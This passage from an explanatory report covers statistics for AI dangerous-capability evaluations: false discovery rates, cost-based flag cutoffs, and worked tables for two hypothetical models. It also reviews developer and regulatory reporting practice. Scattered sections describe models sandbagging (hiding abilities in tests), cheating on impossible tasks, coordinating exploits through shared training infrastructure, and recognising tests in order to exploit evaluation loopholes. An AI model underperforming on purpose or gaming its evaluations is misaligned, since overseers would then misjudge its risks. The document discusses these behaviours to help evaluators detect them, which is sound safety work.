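Hidden abilities also lower the apparent base rate. Suppose 50 of 100 capabilities are present, but the model performs on 20 of them as if they were absent. The evaluator would then estimate that about 30 are present. For ten successes, the evaluator would calculate an LFDR of 48%, when the correct figure is 34%. The error is far larger among unflagged capabilities, where the evaluator would expect to have missed about one real capability but would have missed about 21.

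False failures mainly undermine claims that a capability is absent. They don't make flags less trustworthy, because failures cannot cause an absent capability to be flagged. False successes mainly undermine flags, so an evaluator who reports only flags can concentrate on the grader. An evaluator who wants to rule capabilities out must also show that the test would have revealed them.

To find hidden ability, evaluators need a different test, which could use another scaffold, better prompts or a harmless task that requires the same skill. Each added test is another chance of a false flag. An evaluator who tries four scaffolds and reports the best result would falsely flag an absent capability up to 9.8% of the time, compared with 2.45% for a single scaffold, so the cutoff should be stricter.

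### Results that rise and fall together

Correlation between tests doesn't change the expected number of false flags, but it can push the actual number much further from that expectation. Efron simulated 3,000 tests, of which 300 had real effects, and gave the null results the same degree of correlation as in the breast cancer data. He applied Benjamini–Hochberg with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the share of flags that were false averaged 9.1%, as intended. But it averaged 3% in the 5% of repetitions where the results were least spread out, and 29% in the 5% where they were most spread out.

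This happens even if the theoretical null is correct for every test. Because correlated results move together, the null results in any one repetition may be more or less spread out than theory predicts. If their standard deviation is 1.10 instead of 1, more than twice as many as expected fall below −3. With thousands of tests, the analyst can see this in the width of the central peak, but a battery of 100 has too few results to measure that width well.

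For example, suppose that ten of the 100 capabilities in a battery are present and that the false-flag rate for absent ones averages 2.45%, as before. But now one battery in ten has a shared fault, such as a bad grader update, that raises the rate to 18%. The rate in the other nine must then be about 0.7% to give the same average.

| | Independent tests | No shared fault (nine in ten) | Shared fault (one in ten) |
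|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false flags | 2.2 | 0.6 | 16.2 |
| False share of flags | 19% | 6% | 62% |

The average number of false flags is 2.2 with or without the fault. But a developer who reports that 19% of the flags are probably false would be too pessimistic in nine batteries out of ten and far too optimistic in the tenth. If the tests were independent, ten or more false flags would occur in fewer than one battery in 10,000.

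Bickel's *On "Strong control, conservative point estimation and simultaneous conservative consistency of false discovery rates"* (2004) shows that an estimated false discovery rate can still be imprecise when the number of tests is very large. He analysed 12,625 genes in children with one of two types of leukaemia. With 64 and 79 children in the two groups, the estimated false discovery rate at a p-value cutoff of 0.01 was 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 6.2%. When he used only eight children per group, the estimate was 29%, with an interval from 17% to 100%. He recommends reporting an interval with any such estimate.

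In AI evaluations, a shared scaffold can make results correlated. If its browser tool fails, every capability that needs a browser will look absent. Using more scaffolds reduces this problem, which more tasks alone cannot fix. Under Hardy and colleagues' formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three if the fit between model and scaffold varies as much as the models' real abilities do. An evaluator with 50 attempts might therefore do better to split them evenly between two scaffolds.

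Attempts can even influence one another. According to CSIS, models in training that had accidentally received impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If 50 attempts can share a solution, they may provide little more evidence than one, so the evaluator should isolate them from each other.

Strong correlations between public benchmarks suggest that a model's general ability also links the capabilities themselves. This makes the number of real flags less predictable, although the effect can be small for a short list. In the battery of eight, assuming half of such capabilities are absent, the chance that all five flags are real was 63% if they were independent. With the same five LFDRs, that chance would stay between 59% and 72% under any form of correlation.

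### Signs of each fault

Each of these faults can leave traces in the results, but usually only if the evaluator has planned for them.

| Fault | Signs in the results |
|---|---|
| Lenient grader | The model "succeeds" on control tasks; people reject some of the recorded successes |
| Leaked answers | Success on published tasks but not on fresh versions; correct answers without the necessary work |
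| Cheating | Success on impossible tasks; actions outside the assigned target |
| Weak elicitation | Large differences between scaffolds or prompts; many failures from the same tool error or refusal |
| Sandbagging | Failure on easy tasks but success on harder ones; scores below chance; much better results on harmless tasks that need the same skill |
| Correlated results | Failures that cluster by scaffold, grader or date; control scores that vary more than the binomial formula predicts |

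None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a model that answers only 5 of 50 four-option questions correctly scores below the level expected from guessing, which would produce a score this low only 0.7% of the time. The model may be avoiding correct answers it can identify, or the grader may be misreading its answer format. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out which.

Finding no signs of sandbagging is even less conclusive, because a capable model could fail consistently and plausibly. A developer that rules out a capability should therefore report how it checked that the model was trying.

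## Choosing a cutoff from the costs of misses and false alarms

If 90% of the capabilities in a battery are absent, ten successes in 50 attempts give a local false discovery rate (LFDR) of 78%, so the capability is probably absent. Whether to flag it anyway depends on the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm. If the capability is helping to make a biological weapon, and a flag means only that two experts spend a week reading transcripts, a 22% chance that it is present justifies the flag. If a flag would delay a release by three months, a 22% chance may not be enough.

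### The cost rule

An evaluator can make two mistakes. Flagging an absent capability has a cost, C_false alarm, compared with leaving it alone. Failing to flag a present one has a cost, C_miss, compared with flagging it. If the LFDR is L, raising the flag costs L × C_false alarm on average, and not raising it costs (1 − L) × C_miss. Raising the flag is cheaper when

L < C_miss / (C_miss + C_false alarm)

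The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the cutoff is 0.5, and the evaluator flags any capability that is more likely present than absent. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.9, and the evaluator should flag the capability with ten successes even though it is probably absent.

The table shows how many successes out of 50 are needed for a flag at several cost ratios, using the same success rates as before (10% for absent capabilities and 30% for present ones).

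| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | LFDR cutoff | Successes needed if 90% are absent | If 50% are absent | If 10% are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

In the battery where half the capabilities are absent, an evaluator using a cutoff of 0.9 would flag a capability before testing it, because its chance of being absent is only 50%. Testing then serves to remove flags. Eight successes are about six times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present, but they raise the chance of absence only to 85%, which is still below the cutoff, so the flag stays.

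Suppose this battery has 100 capabilities. With a cutoff of ten successes, the evaluator expects to miss 2.0 of the 50 real ones and raise 1.2 false alarms. With a cutoff of eight, the expected misses fall to 0.4 and the false alarms rise to 6.1. If each miss does as much harm as nine false alarms, the lower cutoff reduces the total expected harm from the equivalent of about 19 false alarms to about nine.

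Nobody knows these costs precisely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm for regulatory purposes. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a capability adds a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, or $10 million on average, and that a false alarm costs $1 million in delay. The cutoff is then 10/11, or 0.91. If the added chance is 0.1%, the cutoff is 0.5, and if it is 10%, the cutoff is 0.99. A tenfold error in the cost ratio moves the required score by only about 1.7 successes in 50, so an evaluator who can judge the ratio to within a factor of ten can still choose a reasonable cutoff.

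The harm from a miss also depends on what the developer would do without a flag. If the same safeguards will apply either way, missing the capability does little extra harm, and the exact cutoff hardly matters.

A flag can lead to different actions at different stages, and each action needs its own cutoff. An evaluator might order an expert review when the LFDR is below 90% and delay a release when it is below 50%. The capability with ten successes and an LFDR of 78% would then get a review but not cause a delay. If the review includes 50 new, independent attempts, it will usually settle whether the capability is present. Fifteen further successes, the average for a present capability, would lower the LFDR to about 0.2%, while five, the average for an absent one, would raise it to 99.9%.

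A p-value cannot replace the LFDR in this rule. With a cutoff of 0.9, an evaluator who treated the p-value as the chance that a capability is absent would flag every capability with at least three successes in 50, including 89% of the absent ones. But a capability with exactly three successes has a 99.8% chance of being absent, even in a battery where only 10% of capabilities are absent.

### What the customary cutoffs imply

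In genomics, a common LFDR cutoff is 0.2, which Efron used for the prostate data. A gene passes only if it is at least four times as likely to have a real effect as to have none, so this cutoff is right only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. When at most 10% of genes have a real effect, a passing result must also be at least 36 times as likely under a real effect as under the null hypothesis. Efron contrasts this with a ratio of about three in ordinary single tests. For a capability with a 10% base rate and a cutoff of 0.9, the required ratio is one, so any result that favours presence is enough.

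Efron's reasons for avoiding a cutoff much above 0.2 are partly practical, since it can give investigators a list with too many false discoveries. This concern makes sense when each entry leads to laboratory work and a missed gene may turn up in a later study. But a developer that missed a dangerous capability might find out only after someone had used it.

Efron also expects investigators to complain about any cutoff the statistician picks, because the list will leave out some of their favourites. Publishing every LFDR, including those of unflagged results, would let them apply their own judgement, though he expects most to want a shorter list. The case for publishing them all is stronger in AI safety, where the reader may suffer harms that the developer does not. A government that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm can't apply its own cutoff if the developer lists only the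 results with an LFDR below 0.5.

A fixed 95% confidence level also implies a cost ratio, but the ratio varies with the battery's base rate because the level always requires ten successes in 50. Where 90% of capabilities are absent, flagging at ten but not at nine is the best policy if a miss costs between 3.5 and 14 times as much as a false alarm. Where half are absent, a miss must cost between 0.4 and 1.5 times as much. Where only 10% are absent, a false alarm must cost between 6 and 23 times as much as a miss. A capability is no less dangerous when the model has many others, so an evaluator who uses the 95% level everywhere is probably too reluctant to flag in batteries where most capabilities are present.

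### Declaring a model clear

Sometimes a developer wants to claim that a model has none of the capabilities in a battery. The null hypothesis is then that at least one is present. The developer runs the reversed test on each capability, with "present" as the null hypothesis, and makes the claim only if every test rejects at the 5% level.

As in the earlier example of 20 success rates below 1%, this claim needs no correction for the number of tests, no matter how the results are related. But even a safe model may fail at least one test. If 20 independent tests each clear an absent capability 95% of the time, all 20 do so only about 36% of the time. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of attempts, assuming that all 20 capabilities are absent and that the success rate for each is 10%.

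| Attempts per capability | Clear at | Chance of clearing one | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 successes | 35% | less than one in a billion |
| 20 | 2 or fewer | 68% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 9 or fewer | 97.5% | 61% |
| 75 | 15 or fewer | 99.7% | 95% |

Going from 50 to 75 attempts is well worth it for a developer that hopes to make this claim, but there is no point in trying to make it with only ten.

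If the developer instead makes a separate claim about each capability, clearing each at the 5% level, and five of the 20 are present, the chance of at least one wrong clearance can reach 23%. Keeping that chance below 5% however many are present requires a correction such as Bonferroni's, which lowers the cutoff for 50 attempts from nine successes to six. The chance of clearing each absent capability then falls from 97.5% to 77%. If all 20 are absent, the developer can expect to clear about 15 of them, whereas the joint claim covers all 20 or none.

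If the all-clear fails on one capability, a developer can't simply report the other 19 as clear, because those would be separate claims made without a correction for multiple testing. Hochberg's procedure handles both cases if the tests are independent. Its first step is the all-clear rule, and if that fails, its later steps apply the correction needed for separate claims.

A capability can pass the reversed test and still have a substantial chance of being present. Nine successes in 50 attempts rule out a success rate of 30%, but if half of such capabilities are present, one with this result still has a 40% chance of being present. The cost rule with a cutoff of 0.9 would flag it, so the same evaluator could both clear and flag the same capability. The evaluator could avoid this contradiction by clearing capabilities only at seven successes or fewer, where the LFDR is at least 96%. But the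 chance of clearing all 20 absent capabilities with 50 attempts each would then fall from 61% to 7%.

Small remaining risks also add up. If each of 20 independent capabilities has a 99% chance of being absent, the chance that all are absent is only 82%. A developer that makes an all-clear claim should report this joint probability as well as the procedure's error rate.

### How three developers decide

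Developers rarely have a battery as tidy as this one, and they combine test scores with expert judgement. Their rules still favour one kind of mistake over the other.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach such a level before the next full assessment. These thresholds help prevent misses, including those that arise because a model improves between assessments, but some alerts turn out to be false. The cyberattack alerts for Gemini 3 Pro were false, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same for that model.

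An alert leads first to an analysis with internal and external experts, then to a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. A false alert can therefore have fairly minor consequences, which justifies a high LFDR cutoff. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold instead. That prevents repeated false alarms, but a developer that moves a threshold after seeing a result could also be explaining away a real warning. Fixing the new threshold before testing the next model would be safer.

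The 2026 framework also adds "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear at lower capability, with proportionate safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two kinds of level separately for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control. This resembles using different cutoffs for actions with different costs.

Google's rules for accepting risk cover models that have reached a capability level and models that have not, but give no separate rule for undecided cases. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, "cannot rule out" was only a temporary verdict, and the risk of a miss depended on the safeguards in place in the meantime.

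OpenAI acted on such a verdict in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

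OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

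If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, a model with critical capabilities would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. The policy accepts false alarms in order to avoid misses. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. It gave no probability that the capability was present, but acting early implies a judgment about how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm. For example, acting on a 20% chance makes sense only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

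OpenAI sometimes words its reports so that they commit the company to safeguards without asserting that a model has a dangerous capability. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, for example, describes a model that the company is "treating as" highly capable in cybersecurity and biology.

Whether the "cannot rule out" standard is more cautious than the cost rule depends on the number of attempts and how common the capabilities are. An evaluator cannot rule out a 30% success rate after one or more successes in ten attempts, or three or more in 20. The cost rule flags a capability at the same scores if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm and half of such capabilities are present. With 50 attempts, however, the cost rule flags a capability at eight successes, while the reversed test still rules it out at nine. If only 10% of capabilities are present, the cost rule needs two successes in ten attempts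 to flag one, so "cannot rule out" is then the more cautious standard.

The standard also gives developers a reason to test well. With five attempts, a developer that waits for a significant result will flag only 16% of capabilities with a 30% success rate, so weak testing makes its model look safe. A developer that must rule capabilities out can never do so with five attempts, so it would have to apply safeguards to all of them.

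Anthropic used to work in a similar way. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model would give enough help with weapons to require its "ASL-3" safeguards, and the company released the model with them. Under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on whether an evaluation "rules in" or "rules out" a threshold. It must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it must give more attention to overall risk, including the effect of safeguards.

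The Mythos Preview card says Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway. That guards against a miss, as OpenAI's decision on Astra did. The card also says that where safeguards already keep the risk low, the company may analyse the threshold in less detail. If the safeguards work, the cost rule supports this, because a miss then changes little.

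For novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, the company's judgement by contrast favours finding that the model falls below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that on a very literal reading of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" by making people more productive. It rejects that reading because it does not match the danger the threshold is meant to capture, and it concluded from expert assessments that the model fell short. Rejecting the literal reading guards against false alarms from a crude definition, but it also makes it easier for the developer to explain away a real capability.

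Anthropic's later documents grade risks as well as thresholds. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on claims it rates as "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In the next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A threshold with only two outcomes could not have shown that change. But "low" does not correspond to a fixed probability in the cost rule, and risks of 1% and 0.01% can call for very different decisions.

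In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's November system card on these grounds. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what higher score would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 13 of 16 participants in one scenario believed that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. He also disputes the decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automating research, citing an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic could meet the first objection by publishing, before it tests its next model, the feasibility score that would count as reaching the novel-weapons threshold.

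## A worked report on two models

Suppose a developer tests two models, A and B, on 20 capabilities each, with 50 independent attempts per capability. As in the earlier examples, the success rate is 10% for an absent capability and 30% for a present one, and the developer flags any capability with 10 or more successes.

Before testing, the developer writes down a range for π0, the share of capabilities that are absent. A's predecessor had one of the 20 capabilities, so π0 is 95% if A has gained none. A has made modest gains on public benchmarks, so the developer's best guess is 90% and its lowest plausible value is 70%. B's predecessor had 14 of its 20 capabilities, and B has improved much more on public benchmarks. The developer's best guess for B is 10%, with a range from 5% to 30%.

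### Model A

| Capability | Attempts | Successes | Flag | p-value | LFDR if π0 is 70% | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 15 | yes | 0.00007 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| A2 | 50 | 12 | yes | 0.0032 | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| A3 | 50 | 10 | yes | 0.0245 | 48% | 78% | 88% |
| A4 | 50 | 9 | no | 0.058 | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| A5 | 50 | 8 | no | 0.12 | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| A6, A7 | 50 each | 7 each | no | 0.23 | 98% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
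| A8 to A10 | 50 each | 6 each | no | 0.38 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A11 to A14 | 50 each | 5 each | no | 0.57 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| A15 to A20 | 50 each | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | no | 0.75 to 0.97 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the developer treats each p-value as the chance that the capability is absent, it will expect 2.97 of the three flagged capabilities to be real. With the LFDRs at the best guess, it will expect 2.02. About four fifths of the difference comes from A3. If the capabilities are independent, these LFDRs imply an 18% chance that all three are real and a 67% chance that exactly two are.

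Before the tests, the developer could have expected 0.44 false flags from a battery like this one. Given the results, the expected number is 0.98, because A3 is right at the cutoff and A2 is only two successes above it.

The two methods disagree far more about the whole battery. If we add up one minus the p-value for all 20 capabilities, the total is 10.9, which would mean A has more than half of them. The same sum with LFDRs in place of p-values is 2.1. Absent capabilities have p-values spread between 0 and 1, so each one adds nearly half a capability to the first total on average. Developers should therefore not estimate how many capabilities a model has by adding up confidence levels over the unflagged tests.

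Corrections for multiple tests shorten the list. At the 5% level, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps A1 and A2, and Holm keeps only A1. Under the rule that weighs false alarms against misses, dropping A3 is reasonable if the two are equally bad, but not if a miss is nine times as bad.

These results also depend on the assumed success rate for present capabilities. If it is 20% instead of 30%, with π0 still at 90%, the developer should expect 2.3 real capabilities among the flagged ones and 0.9 among the unflagged ones, compared with only 0.1 unflagged in the first calculation. The report should therefore state both success rates next to the table.

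### Model B

| Capability | Attempts | Successes | Flag | p-value | LFDR if π0 is 5% | If 10% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to B12 | 50 each | 22, 20, 19, 18, 17, 17, 16, 16, 15, 15, 14, 14 | yes | 0.0003 or less | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| B13 | 50 | 13 | yes | 0.0010 | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B14 | 50 | 12 | yes | 0.0032 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| B15 | 50 | 11 | yes | 0.0094 | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |
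| B16, B17 | 50 each | 10 each | yes | 0.0245 | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| B18 | 50 | 9 | no | 0.058 | 7% | 14% | 39% |
| B19 | 50 | 5 | no | 0.57 | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| B20 | 50 | 4 | no | 0.75 | 99% | 99% | 99.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters for B's 17 flags. Confidence levels and LFDRs both give an estimate of about 16.9 real capabilities. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps all 17 flags. Holm drops B15, B16 and B17, although each has at least a 95% chance of being real under the best guess for π0.

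The most likely mistake is leaving out B18, which has an 86% chance of being present even though its nine successes do not raise a flag. Those nine successes also pass the reversed test, so a developer who relied on that test would claim to have ruled out a capability the model probably has. At the best guess for π0, the developer should expect 0.1 false flags and 0.9 missed capabilities for B, and almost exactly the reverse for A.

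If the developer had used the 90% figure for π0 from genomics, the expected number of real flags in B would have fallen to 14.7, and the report would have described B16 and B17 as probably absent. The developer could have detected the mistake from the results, because the LFDRs calculated with that figure imply that only 26% of the capabilities in the battery are absent, far below the assumed 90%. With the correct best guess of 10%, the implied share is 11%.

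### The figures for the whole battery

A reader also needs totals for each battery and the reasons for the assumed base rate. The figures in brackets in the next table cover the developer's range for π0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for π0 | 90% (70% to 95%) | 10% (5% to 30%) |
| Source of the base rate | Predecessor had 1 of 20; modest benchmark gains | Predecessor had 14 of 20; large benchmark gains |
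| Tests run | 20 | 20 |
| Flags | 3 | 17 |
| Real flags expected | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.5) | 16.9 (16.7 to 17.0) |
| Present capabilities expected among the unflagged | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.3) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.0) |
| Present capabilities expected in the whole battery | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.8) | 17.8 (17.3 to 17.9) |
| Lower bound on the number present, with 95% confidence | 1 | 13 |
| π0 estimated from the results alone | 89% (69% to 99%) | 11% (2% to 31%) |

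The lower bound is Meinshausen and Rice's, with the margin of 19 times the p-value cutoff that the developer chose in advance. The last row gives the maximum likelihood estimate and its 95% likelihood range, which both assume success rates of 10% and 30%. In both batteries the results agree with the outside evidence. If they had disagreed, the developer should have published both estimates, because replacing the original range without saying so would hide that the forecast was wrong.

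Few readers will work through the tables, so the developer should state the main results in words. The summary for A could read: "We tested 20 capabilities and flagged three. We expect about two to be real. A1 is almost certainly real and A2 probably is, but A3 may well be a false alarm, and we are testing it again." The summary for B could read: "We flagged 17 capabilities and expect nearly all of them to be real. We did not flag B18, but the model probably has that capability too."

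The report should also describe how the developer checked for grader errors and hidden ability, because none of the figures above accounts for either.

### Which number to rely on

The number to report first depends on where the range for the base rate lies. The boundaries below are approximate and come from the earlier error calculations for 50 attempts, which reproduced Bickel's finding that confidence levels do badly when most null hypotheses are true.

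**If at most about 30% of capabilities are present** across the whole range, as for A, the developer should report the LFDR first and include the p-value in the table only as a record of the test. The developer should calculate each LFDR at both ends of the range and compare it with the cutoff that the costs imply. If a flag's LFDR is below the cutoff at one end and above it at the other, more attempts will usually show which side it falls on.

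**If at least about 70% of the capabilities are present** over the whole range, as for B, p-values describe the flags well enough, and an LFDR based on a bad guess could describe them less well. The developer should focus on the unflagged capabilities, estimate an LFDR for each, and retest or treat as present any whose LFDR is below the cutoff.

**If the base rate is unknown**, or the range crosses these boundaries, the developer should publish LFDRs for π0 values of 10%, 50% and 90% and draw only the conclusions that hold at all three. For example, A1 counts as real at all three values, while A3 remains unresolved. If the developer must give one figure per capability, it should be the LFDR at 50%. With 50 attempts, that LFDR was at least as accurate as the p-value over the whole battery at every base rate in the earlier comparison.

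Setting π0 to 50% for both models gives 2.7 real flags for A and 16.3 for B. Each figure is within one capability of the one obtained with the best guesses. The implied shares of absent capabilities are 83% for A and 16% for B, from which the developer would see that 50% is too low for A and too high for B.

This fallback is much weaker with only ten attempts per capability. In that case, it is better to run more attempts than to refine the base rate.

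A battery covering several domains may need more than one of these approaches. If cybersecurity capabilities are common and biological ones rare, the developer should report LFDRs first for the biology flags and look for omissions among the cybersecurity results.

### What developers publish

Published reports have often omitted even the counts in the first few columns of these tables. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had solved one easy network challenge and one of three medium ones. One success in three gives a 95% interval from 1% to 91%. For a second set of three network tests, the company reported only that the model generally did better than its predecessor on all three, and gave no scores.

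Other reports gave scores but no rule for interpreting them. In 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but was not there yet. The model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests for which OpenAI gave results, and the company didn't explain what score would have changed its verdict. An LFDR would not have solved this problem, because the developer would still have had to define "present" in advance.

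The number of attempts and the quality of the setup can matter more than any statistical correction. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research with one attempt per task, and at about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better prompts and tools, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. A confidence interval around either original figure would have described performance under the original setup, not what the model could do with more attempts or better tools.

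The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies disclosed about models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their tests of autonomous AI research, while the other five mentioned none. Under "methodological details", the comparison lists test environments, human baselines and the use of quantitative metrics. It has no entry for statistical uncertainty or the number of tests, so a company could do well without giving readers a way to estimate how many flags are false.

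Some newer reports are more useful. For example, a reader could enter many of the counts from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra into a table like the one for A, but would have to supply the base rate. Checks for hidden ability have also become more important. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

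### What the European code requires

The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers have a strong reason to sign the code because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the AI Act.

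Signatories must ensure their evaluations have "internal validity", which means that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The code gives large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power as examples of how to show this, so a developer could try to demonstrate validity by other means. The code sets no minimum power, significance level or format for reporting uncertainty. It also has no rule on correcting for multiple tests or estimating how many positive results are false.

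Its requirements on disclosure are stricter. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to the risks, including how it ran and scored the tests and how it drew out the model's abilities. The office should therefore learn of a result like B18's. The public gets less information, because companies need publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level, so it might report 17 flags without mentioning the eighteenth capability.

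The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what the tasks look like but are too few to check the grading. If a developer drew five of the 50 attempts at A3, there would be a 31% chance that they included none of the ten recorded successes. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it has good reason to when a flag is based on ten successes.

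For each risk, a signatory must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate", so the code would allow an LFDR but not require one. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A developer that recorded its forecasts of π0 and compared them with later results would have evidence of that accuracy. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. OpenAI's 2025 biology verdict did not include such conditions.

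One clause raises a multiple-testing problem but doesn't mention it. It lets a developer skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on all the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Frontier Model Forum says such comparisons are common in the industry.

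Suppose the two models are equally able and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks. Without a margin, the new model would score no higher than the other on all ten in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. With a margin that lets an equally able model pass each benchmark 95% of the time, the new model would pass all ten about 60% of the time. Correlated benchmarks would make both figures higher. A wider margin would let through more equally able models, but also more that are somewhat more capable. The code leaves the margin's size to the developer. As with an all-clear claim, running more attempts per benchmark is the better remedy because it reduces the error itself.

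### American and international guidance

American guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In July, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, which would be a natural place for a table of flags and base rates. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a more general framework for testing, and NIST took comments on it until October.

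NIST gives its most specific statistical advice in a report that it summarises in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, which treats the questions as a random sample, gives intervals that are valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed set of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence does not show that they differ on similar questions in general.

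The report also tests generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. On results from 22 language models across three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. The agency mainly recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For A and B, that means giving the two success rates, stating that the attempts are independent, and saying whether the 50 attempts represent a wider population of tasks.

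The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to use power analysis when judging whether a benchmark has enough questions, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. An evaluator who followed this advice would avoid several of the faults described earlier. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can't help evaluators decide how many flags are real. It also excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and expert assessments, which together make up much of a typical dangerous-capability battery.

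The research paper *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which studies how search and other conditions affect AI models' answers, is a better example of how to report multiple tests than these documents. Its statistical section lists the main tests that the researchers corrected with Benjamini–Hochberg and the secondary analyses that they treated as exploratory, for which the paper gives uncorrected p-values. Readers can therefore see which results the correction covers and apply a different one.

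Developers should make that choice before testing. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps two flags when applied to all 20 capabilities in A. If the developer looked at the results first and then declared only the five highest-scoring capabilities "primary", the procedure would also keep A3, even though the model's performance had not changed.
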